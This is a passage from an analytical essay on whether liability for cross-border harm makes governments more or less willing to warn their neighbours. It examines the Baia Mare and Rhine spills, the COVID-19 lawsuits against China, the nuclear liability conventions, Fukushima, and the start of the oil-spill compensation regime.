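Hungary's foreign ministry first announced that it would seek compensation from Romania and Esmeralda, but not from Australia, which had no state share in the plant. In the end Hungary pursued the companies. It claimed A$181.7 million from Esmeralda, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Tisza claim*. On 27 April 2001, after Aurul refused to settle, the government sued the company in Budapest for 28.59 billion forints, about $102 million, as RFE/RL's *Hungary files suite for cyanide leakage* (2001) reported. The sum covered damage to tourism and the ecosystem, and the cost of restoring the rivers. Citizens, small businesses and local authorities filed separate claims for $3.6 million.

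By then Esmeralda could not pay compensation. The Australian Stock Exchange had suspended its shares on 10 February 2000, and the company had called in administrators in March. Montgomery had argued that Esmeralda was not liable, because Aurul owned the site and was well insured. Aurul reopened in June 2000 with the Romanian government's permission, later changed its name to Transgold, and eventually went bankrupt too. The only penalty Schwabach records is a fine of A$1,360.

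On the Rhine, Sandoz could pay and had reason to protect its name, and it settled the claims out of court. Hungary had a larger loss and two insolvent debtors. It could have sought compensation from Romania, which half-owned the plant, had licensed it and was responsible for inspecting it, but it made no claim there either. García Elorrio's reasons for restraint would apply here too, and Hungary also needed Romania's cooperation to make the other mines upstream safe. The two countries signed a protocol on preventing pollution on 16 March 2000, less than seven weeks after the spill.

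### Did a paying company make governments more open?

The Swiss case is weak evidence that governments are more open when they expect someone else to pay. Switzerland expected Sandoz to pay, and it admitted a lapse in front of its neighbours, which did it no harm. But it made the admission five weeks before the agreement at Rotterdam, and by then its neighbours already knew when the alarm had reached them, so they learned nothing new.

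Romania was fairly open even though no solvent company could bear the liability in its place. It joined the request for UN experts, and its environment minister said publicly that 41 Romanian mines were dangerous. Romania wanted to join the European Union at the time, which probably explains its openness better than anything to do with damages.

Romania took a risk in trying to blame the company, Aurul. A deputy minister, Virgil Diaconu, said his government had sent the plant repeated written warnings over the previous year. This made Aurul look negligent, but it also showed that the regulator had known of a problem and let the plant keep running. A claimant could have used that to argue that Romania had failed in its due diligence. Rather than rely on Romania's openness, Hungary asked the United Nations for independent sampling after the Baia Borsa spill in March, according to OCHA, the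 UN's humanitarian office.

The companies were the least forthcoming in both cases. Sandoz spoke of a harmless dye, Ciba-Geigy did not mention its atrazine, and Esmeralda denied that there was a serious problem. This affects warnings because a government has to get most of its facts from the operator. Two accidents cannot prove a general rule, but there is no sign in either that a government was more candid because a company would be paying, and in both, companies that had reason to fear claims gave out poor information.

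### Alarm systems and the missing payment rules

The Rhine governments responded to Sandoz mainly by spending on prevention. On 1 October 1987 their ministers adopted the Rhine Action Programme, which aimed to halve discharges of about 40 substances between 1985 and 1995 and cut heavy metals by 70 per cent. In 1988 they agreed on measures for storing chemicals, basins to catch firefighting water, and better alarm centres. The commission estimates that the programme cost about €13 billion from 1989 to 1995, mostly for sewage treatment, compared with Sandoz's 36 million marks (about €18 million). It attributes the governments' willingness to pay to public pressure and the chemical industry's damaged reputation. The commission, which has an interest in a flattering account, says the pollution targets were met early, and Giger also concludes that the river became much cleaner.

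The Rhine has seven main warning centres between Basel and Arnhem. When one learns of a major accident, it alerts every centre downstream, along with local authorities and waterworks, and a computer model predicts when the pollution will arrive. Since 1993 Switzerland and the German state of Baden-Württemberg have jointly run a monitoring station at Weil am Rhein, just below Basel, which tests for about 240 substances. Because they run it together, neither has to rely on the other's reports of what is in the water.

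Giger reports that companies now generally report their own accidental releases, while oil spilled from ships is seldom traced to its source. The decision model predicts this pattern, although stricter Swiss and European rules on chemical plants came in over the same period and may explain part of it. Monitoring also detects releases that companies can't report because they don't know about them. In early 2006, tests showed that 4.5 tonnes of dimethylaniline, a toxic chemical, had entered the Rhine without the responsible company's knowledge. The number of alerts has fallen from almost 60 a year in the late 1980s to around 15. Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, describes warning systems in other regions, particularly the former Soviet Union, as nonexistent or at an early stage.

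The Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents covers accidents on land generally. Governments negotiated it through the UN Economic Commission for Europe and adopted it in Helsinki on 17 March 1992. Each party must run a notification system with a designated point of contact. When an accident could cause harm across a border, the state of origin must notify the affected states without delay. The notice must give the type and size of the accident, the substances involved if known, the likely severity, and the time and exact place. Unlike the 1986 nuclear convention, it does not list the cause, which is the most useful fact for proving carelessness, though the "other information" needed for the response could include it. The convention entered into force in April 2000, less than three months after the Baia Mare spill.

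The 1992 convention's only commitment on compensation is that its parties will support international efforts to develop liability rules. Jung (2025), in *Transboundary Water Pollution in Private International Law*, explains that Baia Mare prompted the next attempt, a protocol on civil liability signed in Kyiv on 21 May 2003. It would give people harmed by an industrial accident on a shared river a right to adequate and prompt compensation from the operator, whether or not the operator was at fault, and would require operators to carry insurance or other financial security. With insurance, Aurul could have paid at least part of Hungary's claim. The protocol needs sixteen ratifications to enter into force, but only Hungary has ratified it.

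Governments more likely refused to join because of cost than because they feared that their own warnings would make them liable. The protocol puts liability on the operator rather than the state. A duty to warn requires a telephone line and some staff, and every country expects to receive warnings as well as send them. Compulsory insurance, however, raises the costs of a country's own mines and factories every year, while much of the benefit goes to foreigners downstream. Countries in western Europe also needed the protocol less because the 1976 ruling already let their citizens sue foreign polluters at home.

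However, a right to sue is of little use when the company is bankrupt. Hungary was warned in time to protect its drinking water, but it was left with the cost of the damage to the river.

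## What followed from the damages claims against China over COVID-19?

Unlike Hungary, which never sued Romania over the Baia Mare cyanide spill, the US state of Missouri sued China in April 2020 over COVID-19, which had broken out in Wuhan a few months earlier. Politicians and newspapers in several countries were already demanding money from Beijing. Few of these claims rested on the treaty that governs warnings about epidemics, which has no rule on compensation.

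### What the health regulations require

Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, national authorities must assess an urgent health event within 48 hours. They ask whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, they must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment, and then keep sending case numbers and laboratory results. For a few diseases, including SARS, they must report even a single case. When the WHO hears of an outbreak from another source, it asks the government to verify the report, and the government has 24 hours to give an initial reply.

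No article of the International Health Regulations requires a state to pay for a late or missing notification. Governments that disagree may negotiate, ask the WHO's Director-General to help, or go to arbitration if both have agreed to it. The Regulations limit the restrictions other countries may impose on a country that reports, which is meant to protect its trade, but they don't protect it from claims.

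### December 2019 and January 2020

A Wuhan hospital reported cases of unexplained pneumonia to the local disease-control office on 27 December 2019. The city's health commission sent urgent notices to hospitals on 30 December and published a statement the next day. The WHO learned of the outbreak from that statement and from media reports, and asked the Chinese government for verification on 1 January. The government replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit, and reported 44 cases.

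It is less clear whether China also missed the notification deadline, because the time limit runs from the national authorities' assessment. If officials in Wuhan withheld information from Beijing, that period began later. China would still be responsible for their conduct, because local governments are state organs too.

On 3 January 2020 police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a Wuhan eye doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease. Chinese officials first confirmed on 20 January that it spread between people. In 2021 an independent panel that the WHO had set up at its members' request concluded that Chinese authorities could have acted more forcefully in January 2020. The panel also criticised the WHO's pace and called February 2020 a "lost month" because many governments waited even after the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. China's government maintains that it informed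 the WHO and other countries promptly.

### Demands for reparations

In April 2020 President Trump said the United States might seek a "very substantial" sum from China, and the German newspaper Bild printed an invoice for €149 billion. Trump later named a figure of $10 trillion. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry replied that China was a victim too, and asked whether anyone had held the United States accountable for the 2009 swine flu.

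Lawyers who thought China liable argued that it had breached its duty to notify and so owed full reparation. Their opponents mostly argued that damages did not follow from a breach, because the lost month makes it doubtful how much harm an earlier warning would have prevented. David Fidler, an American specialist in global health law, pointed out in March 2020 that governments had never shown much interest in applying state responsibility to epidemics, since the next one could start in any country.

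There was also no obvious court to hear a case, because China has not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Some lawyers looked to a clause in the WHO's constitution that sends disputes about it to the Court, but the duty to notify within 24 hours is in the International Health Regulations. No state brought a case.

### Missouri's surviving claim

Private plaintiffs and American states had more courts to choose from, and they have filed almost 30 suits since 2020, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025). Many of the suits failed, or stalled because the plaintiffs could not deliver the court papers to the defendants.

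Missouri sued nine defendants, including the Chinese state, the Communist Party, the governments of Wuhan and Hubei province, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It accused them of creating a public nuisance, engaging in an abnormally dangerous activity, letting the virus spread and hoarding protective equipment. A US court can hear a case against a foreign state only if an exception in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act applies. In 2022, Judge Stephen Limbaugh found that none did and dismissed the whole case.

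In January 2024 a divided appeals court revived only the hoarding claim. In *State of Missouri v. The People's Republic of China*, Judge Stras (2024), writing for the majority, considered two exceptions to a foreign state's immunity. One covers injuries that the state's wrongful acts cause in the United States, but it excludes discretionary decisions, meaning choices of policy. Stras counted the alleged concealment as discretionary, along with allowing large gatherings in Wuhan and taking legal action against doctors who shared information. As far as he could tell from the complaint, Chinese law neither required nor forbade any of these acts. He did not discuss the Regulations, which give a government no discretion over whether to notify once an event meets the test.

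The other exception covers commercial activity abroad that has a "direct effect" in the United States. The spread of the virus failed this test because too many other people had to act before businesses closed. Travellers had to carry the virus out of China and eventually to Missouri, officials had to issue stay-at-home orders, and residents had to obey them.

The hoarding claim survived because buying masks and taking over factories are things a private trader could do, and a shortage could follow without anyone else acting. Stras considered the effect direct because of China's market power and its "superior knowledge about the virus". Secrecy therefore helped Missouri's case only because it had let China corner the market. On this reasoning, China would have had a better defence if it had given a prompt warning, so the only form of liability that survived gave states a reason to be candid.

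### A judgment of $24 billion

No defendant appeared, and on the eve of the trial Missouri switched its claim from ordinary tort law to antitrust law. On 7 March 2025 Judge Limbaugh awarded the state $24,488,825,457. He accepted an expert's estimate that the hoarding would cost Missouri $8.04 billion in tax revenue between 2020 and 2051, added $122,941,819 that the state had overspent on equipment, and tripled the total, as antitrust law allows.

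The American law professor William Dodge, in Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri's COVID Suit*, calls the damages "fanciful". He notes that the opinion does not discuss causation, although Missouri was among the last states to order people to stay at home. He also doubts that the law allows triple damages against the Chinese state itself. Finally, he objects that the judge treated nine defendants as one, as if a city official's knowledge proved the central government's.

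The findings about secrecy need similar caution. In *Memorandum and Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, 2025), Limbaugh treated Missouri's evidence as uncontested and found that China's conduct "strongly suggests" it knew of human-to-human transmission as early as September 2019. His evidence for that month was a statement about one suspected death in a confidential database, made by a Wuhan professor who later tried to retract it. He also relied on a US State Department claim that laboratory staff fell ill that autumn, and on purchases of testing equipment in Hubei.

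He then argued that officials would not have closed schools and quarantined doctors unless they knew that the virus spread between people. Quarantining doctors in late December is good evidence that officials suspected this, but schools also close for influenza. The judges in Corfu Channel also drew inferences from behaviour, but they applied a stricter standard and had heard Albania's defence.

Mississippi won a larger default judgment, of more than $25 billion, on 14 November 2025. Most of it is a penalty of $1,000 for each of 20,836,254 hoarded masks, gloves and other items. The penalty for each death that the state attributed to hoarding was $500. Judge Taylor McNeel noted in the *Memorandum Opinion and Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, 2025) that China's default required him to accept the state's factual allegations. Mississippi had dropped the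 Chinese Academy of Sciences from the case after the Academy hired a lawyer. McNeel awarded damages for hoarding but none for misrepresentation. He also ordered the defendants not to conceal a health crisis likely to affect supplies of protective equipment in the United States, but he has no practical way to enforce that order in Wuhan.

### Trying to collect

Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, threatened to seize Chinese-owned assets, including farmland. The Independent's *Missouri plans to seize assets to make China pay a $24.5 billion* (2025) reported that Chinese interests owned about 44,000 acres in the state. A lawyer who has represented foreign governments said it was unclear whether the defendants themselves owned any of that land.

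A creditor who wins against a foreign state can seize only property the defendants own, and can seize the state's own property only if the state used it for the commercial activity in dispute, in this case hoarding masks. The two scientific bodies' property is less protected, but the court had let Missouri notify them of the suit by email, which Dodge considers invalid. In November 2025 Missouri asked the State Department to deliver the judgment to six of the nine defendants, but not to those two.

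China's foreign ministry said it did not recognise the ruling. On 30 April 2025 the Wuhan city government, the Academy and the Institute sued Missouri in a Wuhan court, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *China’s Covid Countersuit*. They want a public apology and about 356 billion yuan (roughly $50 billion) for damage to their reputations, and the court began hearing the case in autumn 2026, as The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears Covid-19 defamation case against US state of Missouri* reported. Experts quoted by Salina Post (2025) thought the countersuit made Missouri even less likely to collect and could expose American assets abroad to retaliation.

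Hubei and the Academy changed course on 31 August 2026 and asked Judge Limbaugh to void the judgment, according to *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决 密苏里州回应* (2026) in The Epoch Times, an outlet hostile to the Communist Party. They argued that he had no jurisdiction over them, that the judgment interfered in foreign affairs, and that Missouri had not shown that anyone broke a contract to ship equipment. Missouri replied that they were too late. NewsBreak's *Wuhan court begins hearing pandemic lawsuit against US state* confirms that China is trying to overturn the ruling.

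### Did the claims make China less open?

Officials hid the outbreak in its first weeks, before anyone had filed a claim. They might have foreseen claims, but they also hid it from the people of Wuhan, which gives no protection against a foreign lawsuit. American intelligence officers concluded in 2020 that local officials had hidden information from Beijing, and fear of superiors explains that better than fear of a lawsuit from Missouri. Limbaugh's explanation, that China kept quiet so that it could buy up masks, fits the central government's purchases in January and February but does not explain why a city would hide the outbreak from Beijing.

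China's later refusals to share data came after the claims were made, so the claims could have influenced them. In June 2025 the WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported that most of the available evidence suggested the virus passed from animals to people, but the group could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information about animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or records of research and safety at the city's laboratories. The group also had not seen the intelligence reports on which some other governments rely.

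A claimant would most want laboratory records. The Institute of Virology is a state body, so a leak there would be far easier to attribute to China than an infection from a market animal, for which the claimant would have to prove that the state had regulated the trade carelessly. Missouri's use of the professor's remark also showed Chinese scientists that an interview about early cases could be used in a lawsuit. A defendant in an American court has to hand over documents to the other side. Dodge thinks China's reluctance to do so is understandable, and the 2026 challenge rests mostly on legal objections that do not require it to produce documents.

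Other evidence suggests that money was a minor concern. In the spring of 2020 two Chinese universities posted, and then deleted, notices requiring official approval for papers on the virus's origin. This suggests that officials wanted to control what was said about the origin, regardless of who was asking. In April Australia called for an independent inquiry without asking for compensation. China's ambassador raised the possibility of a consumer boycott, and in May China imposed duties of about 80 per cent on Australian barley, though it denied that the duties were connected to the inquiry.

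Limbaugh quoted a 2021 American intelligence summary as evidence that China was obstructing the investigation. In that summary, the agencies attributed the obstruction partly to the Chinese government's own uncertainty about where an investigation might lead, and partly to its frustration at political pressure. They also judged that Chinese officials did not know about the virus before the outbreak, which is hard to reconcile with Limbaugh's finding about September 2019.

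Demands for reparations probably made China less willing to cooperate, mainly because they came with accusations. That would be consistent with the Wuhan plaintiffs' demand for an apology, and with a Chinese government white paper, published on the day they sued, which defended China's record on sharing information and called for the search for origins to move to the United States. The sums claimed could also have mattered, since even a one-in-a-thousand chance of having to pay $10 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion. But no court had the power to make China pay anything like that, and Beijing could refuse to recognise a judgment whether or not it released the data. No government is known to have offered to receive the missing data without prejudice to claims, which would be the best test of whether money or blame mattered more to China.

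South Africa's experience shows that a government that reports quickly has more reason to fear travel bans than damages claims. It announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, within days of identifying it, and many countries promptly banned flights from southern Africa, but nobody sought damages from South Africa.

### What the new rules leave out

Governments amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for the states that had not rejected them. The United States, which had proposed a compliance committee in 2022, rejected them. The committee that governments agreed on is to be "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" manner. It cannot award compensation, and the amendments add no penalty for late notification.

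The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted in May 2025, leaves the reporting of outbreaks to the Regulations. A February 2023 draft came close to the Trail Smelter rule. It recognised each state's right to run its own health policy, provided that activities under its jurisdiction "do not cause damage to their peoples and other countries". Later drafts dropped the condition, and the adopted text affirms the right without it. The drafts' explicit provisions on liability concerned people injured by vaccines.

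## Does making the operator pay leave the government freer to warn?

Missouri and Mississippi sued the Chinese state over COVID-19. After a reactor accident, most victims would have to sue the plant's operator instead, because the nuclear liability treaties direct claims to the operator, a rule lawyers call channelling. Channelling could encourage warnings, because a government may lose less by telling its neighbours about an accident if the state is not the defendant.

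### How the nuclear conventions direct claims

A group of mostly western European governments agreed the first of these treaties, the Paris Convention, in 1960. *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2021) sets out its main rules. Only the operator of the installation is liable, and claimants need not prove fault. National law must fix a minimum amount of liability and a minimum period for making claims, and the operator must hold insurance or other financial security. Claims generally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened.

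If a faulty valve causes the accident, a farmer across the border cannot sue the valve's manufacturer. But he does not need to know that the valve was faulty, because he has to prove only that radiation from the plant caused his loss.

The Vienna Convention of 1963 follows the same pattern and is open to any state. It had 48 parties in January 2026, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Burkina Faso steps into nuclear era* (2026). Burkina Faso's legislature approved joining that month, after the country started a nuclear power programme with Russia. Exclusive liability benefits companies that export reactors because it protects them from victims' claims.

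At first, neither convention covered victims in countries that had joined only the other. The Joint Protocol of 1988, one of the reforms after Chernobyl that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA describe, extended the benefits of each convention to people in countries that had joined the other. The protocol would not have helped in 1986 even if it had existed, because the Soviet Union belonged to neither convention.

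In 1997 governments raised the minimum liability under the Vienna Convention to 300 million special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account (about $420 million at the September 2016 exchange rate). A state may set the operator's share as low as 150 million if it supplies the rest. The same day, governments adopted the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which adds a pool of money from its member states and reserves half of it for damage outside the country of the accident. They wanted a worldwide regime, according to the preamble (IAEA, *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*). The convention entered into force only in 2015 and had 11 members when the UK government (2025) proposed to join. Britain became a party on 1 January 2026.

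Countries without reactors had a reason to stay out of the convention, since joining could oblige them to help pay for accidents at other countries' plants. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2026) reproduces an amendment of 13 January 2026 that would exempt them, but only once every party has ratified it.

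The Paris parties agreed their own reform in 2004, but it did not enter into force until January 2022. Members of the European Union had to ratify together, and insurers hesitated over the new risks. The operator's minimum liability rose from about €6 million to €700 million. The period for claims over deaths and injuries rose from ten years to thirty. In most countries insurers still do not cover the extra twenty years, so operators need other financial security for them.

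The revised conventions also cover economic loss, the restoration of the environment and the cost of preventive measures, including further damage that the measures themselves cause. A farmer who pours away milk on official advice may therefore have a claim against the operator, so a warning produces some claims even as it prevents others. The measures must be reasonable, and the court in the country of the accident decides this under its own law. After Chernobyl, Soviet officials complained that foreign precautions were excessive, and under the revised rules a judge in the country of the accident could hear such a complaint.

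### One accident, three layers of money

In *Who Pays?* (2016), Suttenberg, a lawyer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission writing in a personal capacity, imagines a severe accident at a privately owned French nuclear plant that contaminates the Black Forest in Germany. Both countries belong to the Paris Convention and the Brussels Supplementary Convention, which adds public money to what the operator pays.

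Under the rules in force since 2022, the operator pays at least the first €700 million. France then pays up to €500 million, and the thirteen Brussels parties together pay up to €300 million more. If French law set the operator's liability at the minimum, the layers would fill up like this:

| Total damage (€ million) | Operator | France | Brussels parties | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
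| 1,200 | 700 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 700 | 500 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 6,000 | 700 | 500 | 300 | 4,500 |

If an accident did €3 billion of damage, a third of it in Germany, and the French court shared the money in proportion to loss, German victims would receive €500 million of the €1 billion they had lost. German taxpayers would have contributed a little of that through the common layer.

The conventions forbid discrimination by nationality, but they cannot stop a parliament from voting extra money for its own citizens once the layers of compensation have run out. Suttenberg expects this to happen. In his scenario, the damage is €100 billion on each side of the border, the French government compensates the remaining French victims after a public outcry, and Germany cleans up the Black Forest at its own expense. He assumes a hypothetical French cap of €2 billion and adds France's €500 million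 on top. That layer actually disappears once the operator's liability reaches €1.2 billion, but correcting this makes no practical difference when losses are so large.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Contracting Parties to the Paris Convention review implementation and nuclear liability issues* describes member countries working through scenarios for monitoring when the first two layers of compensation run out.

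Now suppose that a prompt warning would halve the damage, and that foreign instruments would trace the radiation to the plant even without one. If the warning cuts the damage from €1.2 billion to €600 million, it saves France €500 million. If the damage falls from €600 million to €300 million, only the operator saves money. If it falls from €6 billion to €3 billion, neither France nor the operator saves anything under the conventions, but the victims' unpaid losses fall by €3 billion.

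So the treaties give governments a financial reason to warn of medium-sized accidents but not of the largest, where a warning would do the most good. This weakens the argument that channelling helps. In the decision model, lower liability discourages warnings of harm that is easy to trace, and a large release of radiation is among the easiest to trace, as Sweden showed in 1986. Governments would still have their non-financial reasons to warn.

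### The Commission's 2006 principles

In 2006 the International Law Commission returned to the question of payment, which it had set aside in the 1990s, and adopted eight *Draft principles on the allocation of loss*. The principles make channelling the general model for hazardous activities. They apply to the same activities as the Commission's 2001 articles on prevention, so they too are limited to harm caused through "physical consequences".

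Under Principle 4, each state should ensure that victims of cross-border damage from activities on its territory can get prompt and adequate compensation. It should make the operator, or where appropriate another person or entity, liable without proof of fault, and require that party to carry insurance or other security. In appropriate cases, it should also require industry-wide funds. If these measures are not enough, the state should ensure that more money is available.

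The Commission says claimants should not have to prove fault because hazardous industries are technically complex and closely guard the details of their risks and operations, so an outsider could seldom show what went wrong. Not requiring proof of fault also leaves a government freer to warn. If the cause of an accident does not affect the operator's liability, the government can report the cause without adding much to the civil claims.

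The operator is whoever has use, control and direction of the activity at the time of the incident. That may be a permit holder, a parent company that controls the plant in practice, or a state, but not an employee. The Commission accepted caps on liability but warned that a cap set too low could become a "licence to pollute".

Under Principle 5, the state of origin "shall promptly notify" all states that an incident affects or is likely to affect, and inform them of its possible effects. The affected states must take all feasible measures to limit the damage. According to the commentary, the state of origin should first obtain the full facts from the operator. The notification should then describe the damage, its likely effects and the precautions people need to take. The Commission treats this as a duty of due diligence that states must perform as soon as practicable, and recognises that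 officials may not be able to establish all the facts immediately.

None of this makes the state liable for the damage. The Commission says that the state is "not necessarily obliged to pay", and that governments have accepted state liability essentially only for outer space. The last paragraph of Principle 4, on additional money, does not directly require a government fund. "Adequate" compensation may be less than full, as long as it is not arbitrary or grossly disproportionate to the damage.

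The principles are based on the assumption that the state of origin has done everything the law requires to prevent harm. If it hasn't, the affected state can still bring a claim for the breach. A government that failed to inspect a plant therefore can't protect itself from such a claim by directing compensation claims to the operator.

The Commission made the principles a non-binding declaration, partly because binding rules would have required countries to harmonise their laws. It did not try to say which parts were already customary law. The General Assembly annexed the principles to a resolution of 4 December 2006 and was still considering the subject sixteen years later, according to its *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022). The duty to notify has a stronger legal basis than the rest because the Corfu Channel case also supports it. The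 commentary cites the legal scholar Phoebe Okowa's view that the 1986 treaty on nuclear notification confirmed an existing duty in customary law.

### Fukushima

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran, and three reactors melted down. Japan, South Korea and China then belonged to none of the nuclear liability conventions, so Fukushima is a test of channelling under national law. Japan's compensation act of 1961 made the operator exclusively liable without proof of fault and, unusually, set no cap on the amount.

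The act excused an operator if a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character had caused the damage, but the government did not treat TEPCO as exempt. The law had required the company to hold only ¥120 billion in insurance or other security for the plant. By April 2016 TEPCO had paid more than ¥5.7 trillion (about $44 billion by Suttenberg's conversion), nearly fifty times that amount.

TEPCO could not have paid that on its own. In 2012 the government took control of the company with a ¥1 trillion bailout and set aside ¥2.4 trillion for compensation payments. Courts held TEPCO liable to evacuees, but in 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held that the state was not liable to them for failing to make the company prepare for a large tsunami.

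Few claims came from abroad, and Suttenberg found that no neighbouring state had brought one by 2016. He attributes this to the winds, which carried most of the fallout out to sea. Instruments detected radiation in South Korea, eastern China and the western United States, but most experts thought the levels posed no serious threat to people, crops or livestock.

American sailors who took part in the Fukushima relief effort sued TEPCO in California, alleging that the company had understated the radiation around them. In 2017 an appeals court let the case continue. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation would have sent the case to Japan, but the convention was not in force at the time of the accident. In 2020 the same court upheld the dismissal of the case, largely out of deference to Japan's system for handling such claims. The sailors spent more than seven years arguing mainly about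 which country should hear their case, and an agreed forum would have spared them most of that.

Japan informed the International Atomic Energy Agency of the emergency on the day of the earthquake. But on 4 April, TEPCO began releasing about 11,500 tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea, with the government's approval, to make room for far more radioactive water, and South Korea complained that nobody had told it beforehand. Fear of liability probably does not explain this lapse, because officials were working in haste and the release was unlikely to lead to large claims.

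The government also informed an ally before its own public. On 14 March, the science ministry gave American forces computer forecasts of where the radiation would spread, nine days before it published any. Like the Soviet messages after Chernobyl, this is evidence against fear of foreign claims as a motive for withholding information.

These events can't show that channelling made Japan more open, because people around the world were watching the plant on television and Japan had little reason to fear paying for damage abroad. They do show how quickly the cost of a severe accident can fall on the government, even where the law makes a company liable for all of it.

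### When the bill returns to the treasury

The treaties provide for public money to back up the operator, as Japan did when it rescued TEPCO. The revised Paris Convention requires the state to ensure payment up to the operator's liability if the insurance is missing or insufficient. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights* describes the state as the "insurer of last resort" beyond the operator's limit. A government may therefore still have to pay for a reactor accident even when the operator is liable.

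The state is also separate from the operator less often than Suttenberg's example assumes. He sets state ownership aside as a complication, but France's power reactors belong to EDF, which the French state has wholly owned since 2023. In the worked example, the operator's €700 million would be a loss to a state company, and France would bear, directly or as owner, at least €1.2 billion of the first €1.5 billion. Where the state runs the plant itself, as the Soviet Union did at Chernobyl, the state is the defendant, and under the conventions it cannot claim immunity in the competent court.

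Channelling also applies only to the people and events that the treaties cover. Luxembourg belongs to neither the Paris nor the Brussels Convention, although the French plant at Cattenom is close to its border. Its residents could still claim from the operator under the revised Paris Convention because Luxembourg has no nuclear installations. But the Brussels Convention's public money is reserved for its own parties, so Luxembourg's government would have more reason than Germany's to seek compensation from France for any remaining losses.

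The revised Vienna Convention exempts the operator from all liability if armed conflict directly caused the damage. If fighting caused an accident at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, victims could have nobody to claim from under the treaty, and their governments would have to seek compensation from the states at war.

The most serious gap is that a warning could give another state evidence against the government that issued it. All the nuclear liability conventions preserve states' rights and obligations under general international law, so Germany could still claim against France for any damage the layers of compensation had not covered. Suttenberg thinks Germany should win, although he expects years of litigation. His view is optimistic if France regulated the plant well, because the International Court of Justice has treated prevention as a duty of care rather than a guarantee against harm.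 But if French inspectors had ignored a defect, a warning that explained the cause would help Germany prove that they had.

Channelling liability to the operator gives the least protection to the governments most tempted to hide something. A careful government had little to fear from a claim even without channelling, but a careless one still faces a claim against the state, and that claim is largest when the damage far exceeds the operator's liability cap.

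In practice the danger may be small. Governments did not pursue claims against the Soviet Union after Chernobyl, and nobody pressed Switzerland about its late alarm on the Rhine once Sandoz was paying. An operator with enough money can satisfy the victims before anyone asks what the inspectors knew. This is probably the strongest argument that channelling encourages candour, but it holds only if the operator can pay for the damage.

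Even if making the operator liable protected a government completely from claims, the government would still face the other losses that can follow an announcement, such as closed export markets. In July 2013 TEPCO admitted that contaminated groundwater was reaching the sea. Within two months South Korea had banned fish from eight Japanese prefectures, including two that have no coast.

### When the operator does not tell the government

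Channelling liability to the operator can leave the government free to warn while giving the operator a reason not to report the incident to it. The operator usually knows first, and the government cannot warn of an incident it doesn't know about. When a leak is hard to trace, a company liable for all the damage is in the same position as the state in the bottom row of the decision model's table, where warning costs 90 on average and silence costs 30.

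Such silence lasted for years at Japanese utilities. In August 2002 the nuclear safety agency disclosed that TEPCO had falsified inspection records at its three nuclear plants during the late 1980s and the 1990s. Some of the false records concealed cracks in the steel shrouds around reactor cores. A former inspector for General Electric, the American reactor maker, had reported one case to the government in 2000. The agency took two years to make the matter public and meanwhile gave the informant's name to TEPCO. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut all seventeen of its reactors for inspection.

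A wider review in 2007 uncovered an event closer to an accident at the Shika plant on the Sea of Japan. In June 1999, control rods slipped out of place during a test, causing an uncontrolled chain reaction that lasted about fifteen minutes. The operator, Hokuriku Electric Power, did not report it and left it out of the plant's records. The government learned of it almost eight years later. TEPCO then found signs that a similar event had occurred at Fukushima in 1978.

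Channelling does not explain these cases, because there were no known victims outside the plants to pay. The companies had more immediate reasons for hiding the faults, including the cost of repairs and of keeping a reactor shut. If people abroad had been harmed, the companies would still have had those reasons, and the prospect of foreign claims would have given them another.

A large release is much harder for an operator to hide than a cracked shroud, because monitoring stations on both sides of a border would detect it. Smaller leaks and near-accidents are easier to hide, though reports of them could warn other countries with reactors of the same design. To learn of these events, the government depends on its own inspectors, the plant's records and employees who are willing to talk. If it doesn't look for them, its ignorance may excuse it from the duty to warn under Corfu Channel, which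 covers only dangers a state knows about. Ignorance would not excuse it for failing to supervise the plant with due diligence, and a claim for that failure would be against the state.

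## Can a common fund pay victims without blaming anyone?

The nuclear conventions rely on an operator that claimants can find. A ship that spills oil can leave, and its owner may be uninsured or a shell company. Governments have therefore set up a fund for tanker spills that pays victims even when nobody can make the shipowner pay. Two newer funds, one for vaccine injuries and one for climate damage, pay without requiring proof of fault.

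### Three layers of money for a tanker spill

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, an intergovernmental organisation in London, runs the system for tanker spills, and its *Explanatory Note* (2025) sets out the rules. Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, the tanker's registered owner is liable without proof of fault. The owner avoids liability only by proving that war or a grave natural disaster caused the damage, or that it was wholly due to sabotage by a third party or to badly maintained navigation lights. The Convention bars claims against the crew, the pilot and the charterer. Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of persistent oil, such as crude or heavy fuel oil, must have insurance, and victims may claim directly from the insurer. They sue in the country where the damage occurred, whereas victims of a reactor accident generally have to sue where the plant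 is.

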